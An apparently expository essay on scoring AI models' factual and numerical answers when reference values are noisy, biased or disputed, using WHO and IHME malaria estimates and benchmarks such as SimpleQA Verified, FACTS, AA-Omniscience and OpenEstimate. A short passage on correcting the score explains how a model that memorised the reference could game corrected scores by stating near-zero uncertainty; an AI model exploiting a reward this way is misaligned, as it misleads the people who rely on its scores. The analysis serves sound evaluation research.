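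Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, simulated a forecast that matched the true distribution exactly. They used average scores over 1,000 outcomes to test whether the forecast was perfect. When they added noise to the outcomes, the test rejected the forecast too often.

The size of the distortion is easy to derive for normal distributions. Suppose the evidence supports N(m, s²), a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², for the true number X. The evaluator never sees X and uses a reference value R instead:

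R = X + b + e

Here b is a fixed bias and e is random noise with mean zero and variance t², unrelated to X. The model reports N(μ, σ²). Apart from a constant, its log score is

log σ + (R − μ)² / 2σ²

Given the evidence, R has mean m + b and variance s² + t². The expected score is therefore

log σ + [(m + b − μ)² + s² + t²] / 2σ²

The mean μ appears only in the squared term, which reaches its minimum of zero when μ = m + b. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero then gives 1/σ = (s² + t²)/σ³, so σ² = s² + t². The best-scoring report is therefore N(m + b, s² + t²). No distribution of any other shape scores better, because this is the distribution of R and the log score is strictly proper.

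Scoring against a noisy, biased reference therefore rewards ranges that are too wide and shifted in the direction of the bias. Suppose the evidence puts malaria deaths at 900,000 with a standard deviation of 150,000, and the reference comes from an agency whose figures run 200,000 too low, with noise that has a standard deviation of 80,000. The 95% range for the true number is about 606,000 to 1.19 million, but the range that scores best on average is about 367,000 to 1.03 million. A model would state that second range with 95% confidence, although the evidence gives it only an 81% chance of containing the true number.

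In this example, bias hurts the honest report's score much more than noise does. With noise alone, the honest report scores 0.02 worse on average than the best one, but with bias as well, it scores 0.91 worse. Training a model for better scores would therefore push it only weakly towards wider ranges but very strongly towards the agency's bias.

Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. If the answer key is wrong 10% of the time at random, a model that gives a claim a 90% chance of being true should give the key a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of marking it true. Under either the Brier or the log score, the model gets its best expected score by reporting 82%.

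All this assumes that the model can't predict the noise in the reference value. A weather forecaster doesn't know which way a gauge will err tomorrow, but a language model may have read the report from which the evaluator copied the reference value. For that model, s and t hardly matter, because the distribution of R shrinks to a single number, and the best-scoring answer is 655,000 with near certainty. The advice to widen the range applies only to references the model hasn't seen and can't guess.

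The error in the reference value may also be related to the true value. When agencies fill gaps with data from similar countries, they pull unusual countries towards the average, so their figures vary less than the true numbers do. If the reference is the best guess of an agency that has all the model's evidence and more, the variance of the reference given the model's evidence is smaller than s², and the best-scoring range is narrower than the honest one. Ranges that are too narrow therefore don't show that the reference values were free of error.

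Noise is fairly harmless when a model gives a single number as its estimate of the mean and the evaluator scores it by squared error against an unbiased reference. The noise adds the same t² to every answer's expected penalty, so the differences between expected penalties don't change. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that this holds only for forecasts of the mean. Comparisons of forecasts of medians and other quantiles can be wrong even when the reference is unbiased. The ends of a 95% range are quantiles, so comparisons by interval score can be wrong too.

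### Correcting the score

The natural fix is to add the reference's error distribution to the model's report before scoring it. In the normal case, the evaluator turns the reported N(μ, σ²) into N(μ + b, σ² + t²) and scores that against R. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that this works for any proper rule. The rule gives its best expected score when the adjusted report matches the distribution of R, and an honest report about X matches it once adjusted. The model can therefore report its distribution for the true value, and the evaluator can account for the measurement error.

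Blurring the reference instead rewards the same excessive width as before. An example of blurring is to replace 655,000 with a spread of values around it and reward the model for matching the spread. Brehmer and Gneiting analyse a published proposal of this kind for the continuous ranked probability score, which treats "is the number at most x?" as a yes-or-no forecast and adds up the squared errors over all values of x. They find that the blurred version is improper, because the best report is still the honest distribution with the noise added.

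With the repair, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true distribution, but scores still aren't comparable across references of different quality. Suppose two equally good models both report the right distribution, with a standard deviation of 150,000, but the first is graded against references with noise of 80,000 and the second against references with noise of 300,000. Their expected scores after the repair are 5.64 and 6.32 (measuring deaths in thousands and leaving out the constant), so the second model looks worse only because its references are noisier.

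Ferro's corrected scores solve this problem by being unbiased, meaning that their average equals the score the model would have received against the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, write out his log score for a normal report and an unbiased reference:

log σ + [(R − μ)² − t²] / 2σ²

Subtracting t² removes what the noise adds to the squared error on average. If the reference also has a known bias b, the evaluator first subtracts b from R. The expected value is then 5.51 for both models in the example.

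A model that has memorised the reference value would defeat either correction. After the repair, it could report the reference minus the bias, with zero spread, and improve its score from the honest report's 5.64 to 4.38. Ferro's version is much more vulnerable. With noise of 80,000 and a stated standard deviation of 20,000, the same trick scores −5.0, and stating a smaller standard deviation improves the score without limit. Weather forecasters can't exploit this because they can't know the measurement in advance, but it makes the unbiased score a dangerous reward for a language model.

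Naveau and Bessac propose another unbiased correction, which averages the ordinary score over the values the truth might have, given the reference. They prove that its variance is no larger than that of Ferro's correction, so an evaluator needs fewer questions to tell two models apart. But the evaluator has to supply a distribution for the truth as well as one for the reference's errors.

All of these methods require the evaluator to know b and t, or to have a well-founded distribution for them. Bessac and Naveau could apply theirs to wind speeds at a station in Wisconsin because an earlier study supplied a reasonable figure for the measurement error. Engineers can test a gauge against a more accurate one, but there is no more accurate count of malaria deaths to test WHO's estimate against. A WHO estimate of 655,000 is equally consistent with a true number of 655,000 and no bias, and with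 a true number of 900,000 and a bias of −245,000. More WHO estimates wouldn't help tell these cases apart if they had the same bias.

It is unsafe for an evaluator to take t from the published interval and assume that b is zero, as the 2010 estimates show. On a logarithmic scale, which suits their lopsided intervals, the estimates are about 2.9 combined standard deviations apart. If both intervals were right and the errors independent, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. At least one agency therefore probably had a bias or too narrow an interval, and the evaluator needs to know which to make the corrections.

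### The malaria figures under different marking rules

The example uses IHME's unrounded figures from The Lancet, 1,238,000 (929,000 to 1,685,000), and WHO's estimate of 655,000 (537,000 to 907,000). It treats both ranges as 95% intervals.

Two of four example answers repeat an agency's figure and interval. The third gives 900,000, about midway between the agencies' figures in proportional terms, with no range. The fourth states that the agencies disagree and gives a range of 600,000 to 1.7 million with 95% confidence.

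The table shows how the answers score under five methods. The 5% tolerance follows SimpleQA Verified and applies only to the main figure. The interval scores are in thousands, and the answer without a range counts as having a range of zero width.

| Answer | Within 5% of WHO | Within 5% of either agency | Interval score if WHO's figure is true | Interval score if IHME's figure is true | Expected interval score, equal-weight pool |
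| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 655,000 (537,000 to 907,000) | Correct | Correct | 370 | 13,610 | 7,400 |
| 1.24 million (929,000 to 1.685 million) | Incorrect | Correct | 11,716 | 756 | 5,900 |
| 900,000 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 9,800 | 13,520 | 11,700 |
| 600,000 to 1.7 million, dispute stated | Not attempted | Not attempted | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,300 |

The expected score in the last column is the average interval score when the true number is drawn from a pooled distribution, which combines several estimates using chosen weights. Here the pool weights the two agencies' distributions equally, so the true number is equally likely to come from either. Each agency's distribution has half its probability on either side of its published figure and 2.5% beyond each end of its interval, with lognormal curves in between.

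Accepting an answer that matches either WHO's or IHME's estimate treats the two equally, but it gives no credit for saying that they disagree. A model would learn to report one estimate without mentioning the other.

When answers are scored against a single agency's figure, that agency's own answer gets the best interval score. The wide range comes second in both cases, with a penalty only a few hundred points higher, while the rival agency's answer gets a penalty of more than 10,000. A model should give the wide range if it is unclear which agency the evaluator will use. If the agency is known, the narrow range around its figure is better.

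Under the equal-weight pool, the wide range scores far better. It is also close to the best possible answer, the pool's own 95% range of about 554,000 to 1.6 million, which scores about 1,200. The interval score uses only the two ends of the range, so an evaluator who wants to give the model credit for explaining the dispute has to mark the explanation separately.

The midpoint comes last because it has no range. If the agencies' figures had also come without ranges, they would have scored about 13,500 and 14,200, both worse than the midpoint. The midpoint also has the smallest expected absolute error under the pool, at 292,000, compared with 338,000 for WHO's figure and 356,000 for IHME's. But under the pool there is only a 3% chance that the truth lies within 5% of the midpoint, 900,000, compared with 15% for WHO's figure and 13% for IHME's. A compromise between two rival estimates can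 therefore limit large errors even when it is unlikely to be close to the true number. Grading single numbers by absolute error would teach a model to answer with the midpoint, even though neither agency thinks 900,000 is likely.

### How the weights decide the result

Equal weights sound neutral, but an evaluator has to choose them like any others. If WHO's distribution has weight w, the expected score of each answer is w times its score under WHO's distribution plus 1 − w times its score under IHME's:

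| Answer | Expected score if WHO's distribution is right | Expected score if IHME's distribution is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WHO's figure and interval | 450 | 14,434 |
| IHME's figure and interval | 10,819 | 911 |
| 600,000 to 1.7 million | 1,348 | 1,192 |

The wide range scores best unless the evaluator puts more than about 94% of the weight on WHO or more than about 97% on IHME. This is reassuring for evaluators who want to reward doubt, because the result doesn't depend on exactly how they weight the two agencies.

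The order of the two agencies is much more sensitive to the weights. IHME's answer beats WHO's until WHO's weight passes 57%. Suppose the evaluator adds a third estimate that relies on WHO's inputs and gives nearly the same distribution. If all three get equal weight, WHO's side has two thirds of the pool. WHO's answer then scores about 5,100 and IHME's about 7,500, which reverses their order even though the third estimate adds no new evidence about malaria. Since agencies borrow each other's data, an evaluator should weight estimates by how much independent evidence they contain.

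Evidence can justify unequal weights. The Sierra Leone survey, for example, is a reason to give IHME's 2010 figure somewhat more weight. Researchers who combine the judgements of individual experts sometimes test the experts on related quantities with known values and give more weight to those who do well. This test is harder to apply to WHO and IHME because the known values come mostly from countries with good records, where the two organisations' methods differ least.

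Whatever the weights, the pool is an answer key in the form of a distribution. If the marker averages a proper score over the pool, a model does best by reporting the pool itself, or the pool's 95% range under the interval score. A model with better evidence than either agency would lose marks for using it. Like Naveau and Bessac's correction, this method averages the score over possible true values, and it rewards beliefs about the truth only as far as the evaluator's distribution is sound. Marking against a pool is therefore still a kind of deference scoring, although the reference now includes uncertainty. It is a clear improvement on a single-number key because it doesn't penalise a model for reporting a real disagreement.

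Using the equal-weight pool also means assuming that the truth lies near one agency's estimate or the other's. The pool gives almost no probability to 400,000 deaths or to 2.5 million. An evaluator who thinks both agencies might be badly wrong can add a third, much broader distribution with a small weight, but must choose that weight without data to settle it.

### Substitutes for the missing outcome

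An evaluator who doesn't want to build a pool can look for a substitute for the outcome. The main candidates are a later measurement, the agency's next revision, and a set of similar questions that do get settled.

Statistical offices revise their economic growth figures as tax returns and census data come in, and Hoga and Dimitriadis note that later versions are typically more accurate. They compared professional forecasts of US growth made at different distances from the quarter being forecast. Forecasts made closer to the quarter should be better, and the evidence that they were was stronger when growth was measured more precisely. A more precise measurement therefore helps an evaluator tell good forecasters from bad ones, even if it still contains some error.

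Marking against a later measurement rewards predicting what that measurement will find, including its bias. A model marked on a future survey of malaria deaths would score best by forecasting how the survey's doctors will assign causes, even if they wrongly attribute deaths from other fevers to malaria. Forecasting the survey is still much better than copying an old report, because it requires reasoning about evidence that nobody has collected yet. To keep that advantage, the evaluator has to record the model's answer before the survey comes out and use a model that wasn't trained on the result.

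Researchers run surveys where they have funding and can travel safely, so a model graded this way would also get little feedback on countries at war, where estimates are often worst.

**The agency's next revision** comes on a schedule, is free to the evaluator, and can be large. WHO first put malaria deaths in 2009 at 781,000. A year later it estimated 655,000 for 2010, which it described on ReliefWeb, a UN information service for aid workers, as 36,000 fewer than the year before. That implies a revised 2009 figure of about 691,000, which is 90,000 below WHO's first estimate. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2011 Briefing on Revised Estimates of Cases and Deaths* (2013) states that the methods had not changed.

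A model that predicted the fall of 90,000 might have detected a real weakness in the earlier estimate. Grading against revisions can therefore reward useful scepticism about published figures, but it also rewards knowledge of the agency's habits, such as when it adopts new population totals. If an agency already uses its evidence well, nobody can predict the direction of its next revision, and the best answer is its current figure with a range as wide as its usual revisions.

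That range can be much too narrow for the true value. By its 2018 report, WHO had revised its figure for 2010 by only 48,000, while the gap between WHO and IHME was 583,000. A range of 600,000 to 700,000 would have contained the revised figure and scored well, but it would have allowed for almost no error in WHO's methods, which were the subject of the dispute. Marking against revisions is therefore still deference scoring, with a later WHO figure as the reference.

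**Similar questions that get settled.** The evaluator leaves the malaria question unscored and asks the model other questions, such as how many people will die of a given disease next year in a country with full records. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator applies a proper score to the model's answers. This rewards honest uncertainty about real outcomes and doesn't depend on an authority's estimate. The weakness is that the model's honesty about uncertainty has to carry over to questions of a different kind.

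There is good reason to doubt that it will carry over fully. A model can learn from Swedish records how much deaths vary from year to year, but not how often doctors misread a family's account of a fever. It might even learn to give well-judged ranges for countries with registers and quote WHO everywhere else, since its rewards would never depend on its answers for those other countries.

An evaluator could narrow the gap by choosing a country with complete death registration, showing the model only a few surveys and some hospital records, asking it for a range, and comparing that range with the register. This would reward the model for learning how far limited evidence can mislead. It would work better for total deaths than for malaria deaths, because countries with complete registers tend to have little malaria.

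Estimators already use a related check on their own models. IHME chose its 2010 malaria model by testing how well candidate models predicted data that had not been used to fit them. But those data came from the same kinds of sources as the data used for fitting. If verbal autopsies overstate adult malaria deaths and the corrections for misdiagnosis miss part of the error, a model that reproduces the overstatement passes the test.

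Settled questions are the best of the three for teaching a model to judge its own confidence, since the other two reward predicting what a particular survey or agency will report. An evaluator who uses them should choose questions that have as little evidence as the disputed ones, and should report calibration separately for questions with little evidence and questions with plenty. Each group also has to be fairly large, because with 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model's 95% ranges would contain anywhere from about 91 to 99 of the answers by chance.

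## How factuality benchmarks handle conflicting sources

Most widely used factuality tests contain no questions like the one about malaria deaths. Their designers drop or rewrite questions on which sources conflict, so that every remaining question has one accepted answer.

OpenAI set this pattern with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues required every question to have "a single, indisputable answer" (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it independently. The team dropped the question if the answers differed, or if the second person thought the answer was open to dispute or would change over time.

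Some of the finished questions still had conflicting sources. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and 28 turned out to have real faults, so the team estimated an error rate of about 3%. One common fault was that reputable sources contradicted each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

### The filtering of SimpleQA Verified

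Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified from the same questions. They first cut the set to 1,218 by removing near-duplicates, respecting website owners' restrictions and balancing the topics. Then they looked for conflicts, using several AI models with web search as well as the pages cited in the original answer key.

For names, dates and other non-numeric answers, the team corrected the answer key where they could. They removed 101 questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported more than one answer. For numeric answers, a language model checked whether every source's figure was within 5% of the answer key, and the team removed the 44 questions that failed. The table shows how the score of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed during this process.

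| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the search for conflicts | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing ambiguous or conflicting non-numeric questions | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing numeric questions with sources outside the 5% margin | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After adding acceptable ranges to numeric keys | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After removing questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

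Removing the conflicts between sources raised Gemini's score by 2.5 points. Accepting approximate numbers, with the questions unchanged, raised it by another 1.9 points, so the tolerance in the answer key affected the score almost as much as the disputed questions did.

The two conflict checks removed 12% of the questions, far more than the 3% error rate that OpenAI had estimated. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong at earlier stages, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty answer key.

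The 5% test would have excluded the 2010 malaria question, but it detects only conflicts among the pages a search finds. If every page repeated WHO's estimate for 2024, a question about malaria deaths that year would pass, with 610,000 as its answer key and no sign that the number was a modeled estimate.

Few large quantities were left. When the team sorted about 200 numeric answers by how much tolerance they needed, only 12 were classed as very large numbers, such as populations and national budgets. One large number in the set is the 2018 visitor count for Edinburgh Castle, for which official figures exist.

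Developers still use the benchmark. *Thomson* (2026), an August report on the continual training of frontier models, includes it among its tests and describes the questions as having "single indisputable answers".

### Disputed claims in FACTS and SFBench

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a Google benchmark of 2,104 questions on subjects that interest many users. Each question had to have only one correct answer, and that answer had to be in Wikipedia. Three people checked every question and answer against the web and marked the answer "accurate" or "inaccurate". They were to mark it "inaccurate" if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if the topic was disputed. They made a correction if a simple one could fix the problem. Otherwise, the team discarded the question.

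A companion test, FACTS Search, has 1,884 questions for models that can use a search engine. Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, was the only possible answer, and was unlikely to change in the next five years. The last condition would exclude most current death estimates, since the agencies keep revising them.

Some benchmark designers rewrite disputed claims instead of discarding them. For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten materials scientists to write claims about what researchers could achieve with current technology, such as making a superconductor from a certain alloy. The writer of each claim rated its feasibility from −2 (extremely unlikely) to +2 (extremely likely), and a second expert rated it separately. If one rating was positive and the other negative, the writer had to revise the wording and could also change their own rating.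 The second expert then rated the new version.

Agreement between the experts rose from 0.56 to 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this increase surely came from clarifying the claims. Two experts who read "low temperature" differently may not disagree about the science, so the team asked authors to give precise values. But an author who changed a rating after a colleague objected may have been persuaded or may have just given in, and the agreement figures don't distinguish between the two. Costello and colleagues also preferred claims that experts would agree on, and chose mature fields partly for that reason.

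Experts could express doubt when rating the 197 finished claims, since +1 means moderate doubts. But a model still has to match one expert's rating and gets no credit for predicting that another expert would disagree.

### Why designers remove conflicts, and what the scores miss

SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric do not include questions on which expert sources disagree, so a high score on them is good evidence that a model remembers settled facts but very weak evidence about how it handles contested ones. For example, WHO and IHME disagree about the number of malaria deaths. A model that gives WHO's figure as plain fact would get the same score as a model that explains the disagreement, provided the two gave the same answers to every settled question.

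Web search doesn't resolve conflicts between sources. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, since the answer to each question is on a web page and reliable pages agree. But a search for malaria deaths in 2010 returns two incompatible figures, so the answer depends on how the model handles the conflict.

The designers have a good reason for removing conflicts. Wei and colleagues wanted answers that were easy to grade, and Haas and colleagues worried that a noisy answer key would hide real differences between models. If the 145 conflicting or ambiguous questions had stayed in, two equally knowledgeable models could in principle have scored 12 points apart just because one agreed more often with the sources behind the key. The top two models on the finished benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were only 3.3 points apart.

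Many of the removed questions were probably just badly worded, which makes them a poor test of a model's judgement. One fault in the original SimpleQA, for example, was asking for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying.

When an answer key allows only one answer per question, removing questions with conflicting sources is the right choice. But the resulting score should not be read as a measure of factual reliability in general. Wei and colleagues warn that SimpleQA covers only short questions with "a single, verifiable answer", but leaderboards seldom include this warning. Designers have already done much of the hard work by finding the conflicts, so they could also keep the real disputes as a separate test, with soft labels that record how opinion is divided.

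### Errors in the answer keys

Filtering doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are right. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels in three older test sets with the verdicts of an automatic fact-checker that searches the web and reads whole documents. The worst mismatch was on ExpertQA, in which annotators had judged AI answers to experts' questions sentence by sentence. In a sample of 100 sentences labeled "definitely correct" and 100 labeled "definitely incorrect", the checker disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels.

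The researchers set aside 14 of the 90 cases because the sentences, such as advice to narrow down a question, contained nothing to check. From the other 76, they drew 30 at random for experts in the closest fields to judge. Without seeing the original label or the checker's verdict, the experts agreed with the checker in 28 cases and with the original label in two.

The 93% figure applies only to labels the checker had already disagreed with, because all 30 sentences came from that group. If the same proportion holds for all 76 such labels, about 71 of the 200 labels were wrong, or roughly 35%. With a sample of only 30, anything from about 60 to 75 wrong labels is plausible. The 110 labels that the checker accepted may contain further errors, since the experts didn't look at those. The rate for the whole of ExpertQA could also be different, because the team chose equal numbers of "correct"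 and "incorrect" labels from just four broad fields.

The experts could also use search engines and AI tools, so they may have found the same pages as the checker and repeated its mistakes. ExpertQA doesn't include reasons for its labels, so the experts couldn't see what had convinced the original annotators. These are real weaknesses, but I would trust the original labels only if the weaknesses accounted for most of the 28 verdicts.

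ExpertQA is the extreme case. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence attached, the checker disagreed with only 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the attached evidence didn't support the label. Experts could not settle 7 of the other 17, and they favoured the checker in 4 of the remaining 10.

One of the 12 shows how an answer key can leave out uncertainty. SciFact treats it as true that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene. For a rare mutation, it estimated that carriers had 2.26 times the odds of the disease, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 5.15. This is weak evidence of a substantial risk, but a model that rejected the unqualified claim because of it would be marked wrong.

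Another SciFact label seems out of date. It relies on research that found no increase in serious heart problems among adults taking ADHD medication, but later studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well experts label claims. They hid 143 claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After three rounds of reviewing AI agents' verdicts and reasons, they reached 90.9%. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 claims, so the 60.8% mainly reflects how often specialists catch a subtle mistake in a long report, and their labels on ordinary claims may well be more accurate.

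The team lets people revise the answer key. When a model's verdict differs from a label, the model has to submit evidence, and an auditor decides whether to change the label before scoring. This should work well for outdated labels like the one on ADHD medication, but it helps less with lasting disputes. The key has an "inconclusive" label for claims with missing or conflicting evidence, but the main scoring merges it with "contradictory", so the claim that malaria killed 655,000 people in 2010 could fall into the same category as the claim that it killed ten million.

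### Wrong guesses and abstentions in AA-Omniscience

FACTS ranks models by accuracy, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. On FACTS Parametric, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 55.7%. GPT-5 was more reliable when it answered, getting 64.3% right compared with o3's 58.2%, but it declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, then converts the total to a scale from −100 to 100. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, and the prompt tells models to answer only when confident. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above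 zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. The highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus.

Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This comparison probably understates the improvement, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

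The company also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. Carbon's figures imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Carbon has the higher net score of the two because it guessed much less.

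Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index of models, and the hallucination rate counts for another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. So developers who care about that ranking have some reason to train models to abstain.

These abstentions concern facts that somebody knows. Jackson and colleagues also required each question to have a single correct answer, and had an automated system revise or remove ambiguous ones, such as a question about the output of a copper mine at full capacity. A low hallucination rate therefore shows that a model can often tell when it hasn't learned a fact, but not whether it can tell when the experts are unsure too. None of the grader's four categories clearly fits an answer that reports two conflicting figures. The grader gives no credit even for rounding the correct answer from 24.8 to 25.

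### Asking for a distribution in OpenEstimate

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) ask models for a probability distribution instead of a single answer. They wrote 178 questions using a US health survey, a database of company finances and a set of job listings. For example, one question asks for the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and sets its centre and spread.

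The researchers can compute the answers to these questions because they hold the individual records. They choose up to three conditions at random, select the people or companies that meet them, and take the average. Because the conditions are random, the result is unlikely to have appeared in print, so a model has to reason from related facts and is uncertain of the answer.

Renda and colleagues measure accuracy by the distance between the centre of the model's distribution and the true average. They evaluate the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score, and check calibration by counting how often the truth falls in each quarter of the distribution. For comparison, they compute a statistical estimate from a few randomly drawn records. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models they tested.

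| Questions about | Closer to the truth than an estimate from 5 records | Closer than an estimate from 30 records | Distribution's penalty, relative to the 5-record estimate (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 1.17 |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 1.01 |
| Jobs and pay | 37% | 9% | 2.42 |

On health questions, o4-mini's central estimate was usually more accurate than one based on five random patients, but its full distribution scored slightly worse than theirs. On pay, looking up five job listings would have been much better than asking the model. The finance result hardly changes with more records, probably because a few very large companies dominate the averages and even 30 records give a poor estimate.

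The models were often overconfident. On the finance questions, even the best ones needed about three standard deviations either side of their central estimate to cover 80% of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution would need about 1.3. All the models also tended to overestimate. A model's stated uncertainty was useful for predicting its accuracy on health questions but less reliable on the other two subjects. Changing the prompt or how the distribution was requested made little difference.

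These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Qwen3-235B, and may not apply to current models. AA-Omniscience scores have risen since then, which is a reason to expect improvement, although abstaining from a question is easier than giving a well-judged range.

OpenEstimate applies the idea of marking a model on similar questions with known answers. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that even these answers may contain some sampling error because they come from a limited number of records.

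## Studies that keep expert disagreement in the answer key

Some researchers keep disputed questions in their tests and grade answers against soft labels, which record how the experts split. If six of ten malaria specialists think the disease killed more than a million people in 2010 and four disagree, the soft label for that claim is 60% yes and 40% no. An ordinary answer key would contain only "yes".

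### How a majority answer penalises an honest model

If the evaluator replaces each soft label with the majority answer, a model that matches the experts' split looks underconfident, as with the two-to-one votes on educational assessment. If ten experts split 6 to 4 on every claim, a model that gives the majority answer with 60% confidence each time is always marked right, so its confidence is 40 percentage points below its measured accuracy. A model that gave the same answers with 100% confidence would look perfectly calibrated.

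Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration should not be measured against the majority answer when people disagree. A model that predicted exactly how people's votes would split could get a perfect calibration score only by reporting probabilities that differed from that split.

A proper scoring rule doesn't favor honesty if the evaluator applies it to the majority answer. Under the Brier score, the honest model's penalty is then (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 per claim, and the certain model's is 0. But if the evaluator scores each model against all ten experts' answers and averages the results, the honest model does better, with a penalty of 0.24 compared with 0.40 for the certain model.

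Baan and colleagues tested their argument on real votes from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The collection's makers had picked pairs on which an earlier group of five annotators had disagreed. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, with an imaginary "oracle" that predicts the 100 votes exactly. They also tested RoBERTa after temperature scaling, a common adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule.

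| Predictor | Accuracy against the majority | Calibration error against the majority | Average distance from the actual votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Oracle | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The oracle has the highest calibration error of the three. Temperature scaling seems to fix RoBERTa's calibration almost completely, but the adjusted probabilities are hardly any closer to how people voted. The adjustment reduced the number of very bad predictions but also made some that had been almost exactly right worse.

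### Marking against the votes

As a remedy, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the votes on each question separately. Their main measure is the distance in the last column of the table, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. If the votes split 60%, 30% and 10% among three answers and the model states 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance is half of 20 + 15 + 5, or 20 percentage points.

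They also suggest two simpler checks. One uses entropy to compare the spread of the model's probabilities with the spread of the experts' votes. It can't detect when the model favors the minority answer, so a model that assigns 40% to yes when 60% of experts say yes gets a perfect score. The other counts how often the model ranks the possible answers in the same order as the experts. It detects that error but treats a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike.

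The distance Baan and colleagues use is a proper scoring rule, as they call it, only if the evaluator knows the exact division of opinion. With one expert per question, it is the unsquared gap between the model's probability and the expert's answer, so a model can score better by overstating its certainty. This can still happen with a few experts. Suppose 80% of a profession would say yes and the evaluator asks three members at random. All three say yes 51% of the time, so a model gets the smallest expected distance by stating 100%. Squaring the distance solves the problem, which hardly matters with 100 votes per question, as in ChaosNLI.

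Most test sets have far fewer votes than that. If 60% of a profession holds a view, the share in a random sample of 100 members is typically off by 5 percentage points, and the share in a sample of five is typically off by 22. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that few datasets have enough votes, and that annotators' careless mistakes can look like real disagreement.

Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, proposes a smaller change. Ordinary calibration error sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of claims that the key marks true. SMECE replaces that share with the average soft label:

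SMECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average stated probability in bin b − average soft label in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. In the ten-expert example, both averages are 60%, so the honest model's error is zero. If every label is 0 or 1, SMECE equals the ordinary calibration error.

In one of Leznik's simulations, a model stated the correct probability for every case, and the evaluator rounded each probability to yes or no before measuring calibration. The ordinary error was 0.1151 with both 500 and 10,000 cases, so collecting more data didn't reduce it.

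Averaging within bins hides some mistakes. Suppose 90% of experts accept each claim in one half of a test and 30% accept each claim in the other half. A model that states 60% for every claim has a SMECE of zero, although it is 30 points away from the experts on each one. The question-by-question distance would show these errors, so SMECE is better used alongside it than in its place.

SMECE also treats the soft label as correct. Leznik's main example is a radiologist who says she is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer. A model that also says 70% gets a perfect score. But if biopsies show that only half of the scans she rates at 70% are cancerous, both she and the model are overconfident by 20 points. Leznik argues that a biopsy doesn't show whether 70% was a reasonable belief. That is true of one scan, but over many scans the biopsies show whether her 70% can be trusted, so an evaluator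 who has the results should use them.

### Doctors who are unsure and doctors who disagree

A vote records one answer per expert, so it doesn't record how unsure each expert was. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) accounts for both individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts in a test of AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs. Each dermatologist ranked candidates from 419 possible conditions by likelihood, with ties allowed. Each list shows one doctor's uncertainty, and the differences between lists show the disagreement.

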